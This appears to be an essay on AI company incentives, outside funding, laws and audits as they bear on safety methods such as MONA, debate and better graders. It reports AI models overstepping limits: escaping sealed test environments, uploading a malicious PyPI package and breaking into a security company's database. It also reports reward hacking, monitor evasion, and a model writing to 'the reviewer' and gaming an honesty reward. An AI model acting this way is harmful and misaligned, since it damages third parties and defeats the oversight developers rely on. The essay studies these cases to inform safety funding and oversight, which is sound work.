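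MONA fits Roger's condition in a different way, because an unsafe version is easy to find. Farquhar and colleagues tried using the result a second, fixed model achieved after each action in place of the overseer's forecast. This brought back the hidden use of nationality on the loan task, although the change seems sensible and saves the overseer work. In general, forecasts that depend more on real outcomes give higher measured rewards and less safety. A company that compared versions by measured reward would therefore tend to choose a less safe one, even if it had thought of short-sighted training by itself.

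### Would evidence persuade them to pay?

Suppose MONA makes a coding agent 5% less useful but prevents bugs that would have made it 2% less useful to customers, for a net loss of 3%. A company that cares only about its product won't use MONA. Researchers could change that by finding better ways to produce the forecasts MONA relies on. If the 5% loss fell to 1%, the company would gain by adopting MONA even if it ignored safety. Or researchers could show that ordinary training creates a hidden danger, which might persuade the company to accept the 3% net loss.

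The evidence for such a danger is still thin. The MONA experiments show that ordinary training can teach a model to set up hacks and evade a monitor, but Farquhar and colleagues built the tasks to make this possible, and their two experiments with language models had only two steps each. The growth of reward-seeking in o3 suggests that training can make models pursue what their graders reward, but it doesn't suggest that the models were carrying out long plans nobody could see.

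Roger guessed that the AI systems companies first use to greatly speed up safety research wouldn't have invisible problems of this kind. He would rather companies spent the same money on AI control or on using weaker models where possible. He said he would change his advice if MONA's tax were tiny or if there were decent evidence that it prevented invisible hacks with catastrophic consequences. Another commenter also doubted that MONA would perform well enough to justify a share of a company's safety budget.

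This is a reasonable position for a company with a fixed budget today. It is a less convincing reason not to do the research, because somebody has to produce the evidence Roger asked for. A useful project would train two long-running agents on the same realistic work, one with MONA and one without, and have experts look for hidden shortcuts months later. If they found none in the agent trained without MONA, companies could save the money they would have spent on it. Customer complaints won't provide this evidence, so *p* could be fairly high even though *a* depends on the result.

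Justifying a tax for debate would require evidence about deception, the area where Roger wanted safety researchers to work. But the theory behind debate doesn't protect against two schemers that cooperate, so a project that tests whether debate keeps reward-seeking from growing is more likely to succeed than one that relies on debate to catch a schemer.

### Would they make safety research go faster?

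Debate could also be worth developing if it made AI better at safety research. Elasky and colleagues found that the pairs in which a critic helped differed from the others in two ways: the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarizing them. With only five pairs, this is still a hypothesis, and they don't know whether it applies to work that no program can check.

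Debate may not yet help much with the judgments that safety research needs most. In the *TASTE* test, even the best model was much worse than an expert at predicting which safety proposals other experts would prefer. A model with such poor judgment has little to offer as a critic when an expert is choosing between two proposals. It might still help by finding particular flaws that the expert can confirm, such as a missing control group. Debate research aimed at such flaws could speed up safety work sooner than research on using debate to choose between agendas.

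MONA seems less likely to speed anything up, and Shah didn't defend it on those grounds. An overseer who has to approve each step of a research project can reward only approaches that look promising in advance, so MONA might even slow the work down. But the overseer has to forecast which steps will turn out well, and a debate about whether a step is wise could help with that. Shah suggested combining MONA with an oversight method on a difficult task with many steps and no answer key. At the time, he knew of no work on systems that combined safety methods this way.

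## How laws, incidents and outside funding change company incentives

Shah and Roger tried to predict what AI companies would do about debate and MONA, but other people can change what companies do. A new law or an embarrassing incident can lead a company to adopt a method it would have ignored, which raises *a* in the simple model and makes a safety researcher's work on that method more likely to be used. The same law or incident can also push the company to develop the method itself, which lowers *p* and makes the researcher's work less likely to be needed.

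### Making a hidden failure expensive

Suppose a model has a hidden flaw with a 1% chance each year of causing $10 billion of damage. Better oversight would cost $10 million a year and halve that chance. This would prevent $50 million of expected damage a year, so the oversight is well worth buying. But if the company expects to pay for only $500 million of the damage, the oversight would save it just $2.5 million a year, so it won't buy it. If the courts would make the company pay $3 billion, it would save $15 million a year and have a good reason to buy the oversight.

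A company can collect much of the value its systems create without bearing a similar share of the harm from a catastrophe. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) gives this gap as one reason why companies may neglect large-scale risks. Liability narrows the gap, but a company can't pay more than it has, and a severe enough disaster may leave nobody alive to sue it. Victims also have to show what caused the harm, which isn't always possible.

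A company's reputation depends on what people hear about. Delaney and colleagues point out that RLHF helps a company's reputation by making its chatbot less likely to insult people, while debate was too early in development to help with products. They also note that failing a safety test can damage a company's reputation, which is a reason not to run hard tests. Recruitment is a partial exception, because researchers choosing an employer can recognize good safety work that customers would never see.

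A legal duty can apply before anything goes wrong, but companies may be able to meet it with weak tests. Suppose a law requires developers to test whether their models deceive people. One company asks its model a thousand factual questions in what is obviously a test, while another gives its model month-long jobs and pays experts to look for hidden cheating. Both have obeyed the law, but the first has spent far less and probably got a more favorable result.

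Delaney and colleagues expect companies to want to develop safety tests themselves, partly to influence what regulators adopt. Hiring outsiders helps, but a company can choose an outsider known for easy tests. The researchers cite financial auditors, who seem to have been too lenient for this reason. They recommend that governments and philanthropists support work on safety tests even if companies already do a lot of it.

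### What Anthropic changed before and after the break-ins

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had used an unknown vulnerability to escape a sealed test environment, in an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), this prompted Anthropic to investigate its own tests. The company found three cases in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security exercises. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left them connected.

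In the most worrying case, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public repository of Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used a login that one of them leaked to get into a security company's database. Anthropic concluded that the model had dismissed strong evidence that its internet access was real, and had been willing to cause harm to finish its task.

The obvious remedy is to cut test environments off from the internet properly. Anthropic believes this alone would have prevented the incidents, but it also added stronger isolation and a program that blocks escape attempts as they happen. The threat of prosecution encourages the same kind of fix. A lawyer quoted in SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent* argues that prosecutors would have to investigate if a victim filed a criminal complaint. He may be overstating this, since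 prosecutors in many countries can choose which cases to pursue. Even if he is right, a company can avoid this liability by sealing its test environments, without improving its graders.

Anthropic also worked on its graders, but much of that work came before the break-ins. In February it threw away three days of training on Mythos Preview because the model had started writing notes to "the reviewer", even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. The model had also learned to exploit a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. In April Anthropic stopped all changes to its training environments for about a month because staff were building environments faster than anyone could check them. It flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems such as reward hacking and broken tasks, and put them back into use only after repairing them.

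These repairs are good evidence that companies will spend heavily on graders without a public scandal, which supports a low *p* for Project A. But the repairs were incomplete, because human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings from the automated monitors as false alarms and left flawed environments in training.

The break-ins gave Anthropic further reasons to improve oversight. Its pre-release tests hadn't revealed misalignment this severe, so it added new ones, including a security exercise that can only be solved by going outside the permitted area. It also published the experiment with Hacker Opus, a model it had trained on 80 flawed environments. In simulations, Hacker Opus broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems. Before this training, the model did not misbehave as severely, and neither did several released models.

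Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both named their training environments as a source of the problem. This links bad grading to incidents that make headlines, so even a company worried only about bad publicity has a reason to improve its graders. But Anthropic couldn't find a single root cause for the biased reasoning in Mythos 5, so better graders might not have prevented that incident.

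Anthropic also tested whether its monitors would have caught the break-ins. The new blocking program caught this kind of behaviour reliably, but a separate monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the event missed the Mythos 5 case because it classified the environment as simulated based on that reasoning. The blocking program may be enough for break-ins alone, but the other monitor's error is more worrying for scalable oversight, since an AI grader with the same weakness would accept a bad safety plan that came with a convincing explanation.

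### OpenAI's pauses and safety cases

In August, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer, partly to gather more evidence of alignment. The company also extended its monitoring, which adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

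That is a substantial alignment tax, and OpenAI accepted it within weeks of the Hugging Face incident. Estimates of *a* based on what companies would accept in a year without a major incident may therefore be too low. However, the incident wasn't OpenAI's only reason, because it also had early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach its "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability. Competition also continued, and Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping.

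On September 20, another OpenAI model escaped from a restricted training environment through a gap in the filtering of internet addresses. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) connects this escape to a second pause. *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how OpenAI then moved frontier training offline and had its strongest models search for ways out. Containment is attractive to fund after an incident because progress is easy to see. If a model reaches the internet, engineers know that containment has failed and can close the gap, but they get no such signal when a grader accepts a subtly bad research plan.

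OpenAI's safety cases could have more effect on oversight. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It describes full safety cases as a long-term aim and says they will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

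Whether this leads to better graders depends on what evidence the reviewers accept. During training, the safety case can rest mostly on containing the model. But a model that helps staff or customers needs access to files, tools and often the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) therefore relies more on containment and monitoring during training, and more on alignment and controls around the model as it gains access. OpenAI requires a safety review before each new stage and says it held back GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its standards.

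Suppose a delayed release costs OpenAI $10 million a day, and a better way to check for reward-seeking would satisfy the reviewers two weeks sooner. The method is then worth up to $140 million to OpenAI, even if no customer would notice it. It is worth this much only if the reviewers would refuse to approve the model without evidence from the method. If they would also accept a reassuring document based on easy tests, OpenAI will write one instead. OpenAI still appoints most of the people involved in the review, although a committee of its foundation's board may oversee their decisions.

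### Auditors and reporting duties

Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed in a voluntary accord with the White House to hire outside auditors by the end of December 2026. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later. The companies may choose their auditors before they know exactly what standards they have to meet.

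State and EU laws add duties that companies can't simply drop. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) describes the three state laws, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) explains the Illinois audits:

| Place | Main duties for large frontier developers | Start |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | January 2026 |
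| New York | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours | January 2027 |
| Illinois | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit | January 2027, audits from 2028 |
| EU | Assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents | Fines possible since August 2026 |

New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation, which is at most 0.2% of revenue for any company large enough to be covered. The EU can fine a company much more, up to 3% of its worldwide revenue, or $300 million for one with $10 billion in revenue. But a large fine for missing paperwork mostly gets companies to complete the paperwork. OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices meet the California law and the EU's code of practice. The framework describes some of the company's internal practices as going beyond these rules,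 so the rules can't be the reason for those practices.

The rules may also not cover the stage at which problems first appear. OpenAI applies this framework's risk process to released models and, in some cases, to internal models that might get around oversight. The break-ins happened during tests, and The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026) reports that some lawyers think the EU law's research exemption covers such testing.

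Reporting can still improve oversight indirectly. OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search about 141,000 transcripts of its own tests, and it found the first three break-ins that way. It found the fourth because, while assembling records for METR, it noticed transcripts that its first search had missed. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts more widely and found nothing else as serious. In October it described some milder cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), including models that worked around access restrictions on real websites.

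METR's agreement with Anthropic, a useful comparison for future audits, gives METR eight weeks with an option to extend, wide access to transcripts, and permission to question staff about confidential matters. An auditor with this access could sample training environments, plant flaws in some outputs and measure how many the company's graders miss. A company facing that audit would have a direct reason to buy better graders. If the auditor only checked whether the company followed its own published framework, the company would have a reason to publish an undemanding framework.

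### Who pays outsiders, and for what

In early 2025, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) expected to spend about $40 million on technical safety research over five months. The organization's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) offered grants of roughly $50,000 to $5 million, with a deadline of April 15.

None of the 21 research areas in Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025) was debate itself. The guide mentions debate mainly as a method for researchers to try to break. It suggests testing oversight methods such as debate in control evaluations, one of the funder's favourite areas, where one team makes an AI try to sabotage its developers and another team tries to stop it. In another area, it suggests checking whether debate still corrects human mistakes when a model is trying to exploit those mistakes. People could also apply to write about the case for debate, but the funder set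 a high bar for applications in that area.

Work on making debate perform better on ordinary tasks would have fitted the list poorly, although Open Philanthropy expected to fund some work outside it. The list is closer to what Roger wanted than to what Shah wanted. The guide uses similar reasoning for misbehaving agents, excluding mere mistakes because developers should fix those as they make models more capable.

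Other funders have been more supportive of debate. The UK AI Security Institute launched its Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million, offering grants of up to £1 million and free computing power for some projects. It invited complexity theorists to work on oversight methods such as debate. Anthropic was one of the project's backers. OpenAI had already announced $10 million of Superalignment Fast Grants in December 2023, with grants of $100,000 to $2 million and scalable oversight among the topics. Company grants can support work that a product team wouldn't do, but they also let companies influence which of their problems outsiders study.

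Outsiders can find an error in a theorem about debate without a frontier model. They can also train open models to cheat and test whether a critic detects it, or pay to use released models as judges. But they can't easily find out whether a grader stays reliable through months of training a company's best model, and they don't see the environments in which Anthropic found so many faults. The company also decides what access they get. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* links to a report that Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI, the first time it had left the institute out of pre-release testing.

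Outside money is therefore probably most useful for theory, attacks on proposed methods and small experiments that a company can repeat on its own models. A $2 million grant for large-scale training may produce much weaker work than a company could do itself, unless the company agrees to help.

### Research, pressure or a more profitable method

Guest and colleagues advise public-interest funders to back alignment work that specifically reduces accident or misuse risks. Companies already have strong reasons to make AI more useful, so funders should prefer projects that reduce risk a lot relative to how much they increase usefulness. Applicants should explain why their project reduces risk in particular, and critics should look for flaws in the explanation.

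This is sensible advice for choosing between similar projects, but a ratio doesn't show how much risk a project removes. A project that removes 0.001 percentage points of risk and has no commercial use has an infinitely good ratio, yet one that removes 0.1 points and also improves a product may still be better to fund. Guest and colleagues partly allow for this. They don't want funders to support only the projects with the best ratios, since those may already have enough money and experts disagree about which they are.

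Outside funding can pay for the research itself or for pressing companies to move effort from capabilities to reliability. Greenblatt prefers the second in most cases. In Redwood Research's essay, he doubts that commercial incentives will solve the problem, but he explicitly leaves out publicity, outside pressure and staff morale, so his pessimism is about companies that nobody is pressing.

Suppose $2 million pays for five years of one researcher's work, and a campaign that costs the same has a 10% chance of persuading a company to move 150 engineers to reliability for six months. The campaign would add 75 years of work if it succeeded, or 7.5 on average. Anthropic has made a move of this size, temporarily reassigning about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. ITPro presents this as a response to the break-ins, but Anthropic's account suggests that most of the reassignment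 happened in the spring, before the break-ins, so a campaign in June could have claimed credit for a decision the company had already made.

Pressure also affects the quality of the work less than the quantity. The company will probably assign the engineers to faults it can measure, so the campaign might lead to 7.5 years of work resembling Project A, while the grant funds five years of Project C. However, moving engineers away from capabilities work could slow AI progress a little, which funding research directly doesn't do. But more reliable products might later bring in more money for capabilities work.

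A funder could instead look for methods that make AI both safer and more profitable within about a year. Some people in AI safety call these "alignment windfalls", as opposed to "alignment taxes". RLHF is the usual example. Leike estimated that it made up 5–20% of the cost of an early instruction-following version of GPT-3, and it paid for itself many times over. Another example is Elicit's research assistant, which splits a literature review into small steps that users can check. Customers need accurate answers, so the company can sell the transparency that also makes the system easier to supervise.

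Companies will adopt a windfall once they know about it, so *a* is close to 1. But they are also looking for profitable methods themselves, which tends to make *p* low and *c* high. The exceptions are methods that take years of unpromising experiments to become profitable, which companies that plan a few months ahead can miss. Debate may be one of these methods if Shah was right about how much design work it needs.

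Even a real improvement in safety can make the public worse off, which Guest and colleagues call the dangerous valley problem. Suppose a system has a 10% chance of causing a disaster if released, and the company won't release anything above 3%, so the system stays in the laboratory. If a better grader then cuts the risk to 2%, the company releases the system and the public faces a new 2% risk. The better grader could still help if a careless rival would have released a system with a 10% risk anyway. Guest and colleagues suggest licensing as one remedy, so that a regulator can block a release that is profitable for the company but too risky for everyone else.

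Both a regulator and the auditors in Illinois would need good tests to do that. A law can't usefully require companies to pass a test for reward-seeking if no reliable one exists. A funder could pay outside researchers to develop such a test on open models, and then pay for the work of getting regulators and auditors to adopt it. Companies would then need the test to release their products, even if they would never have bought it for their customers' sake.
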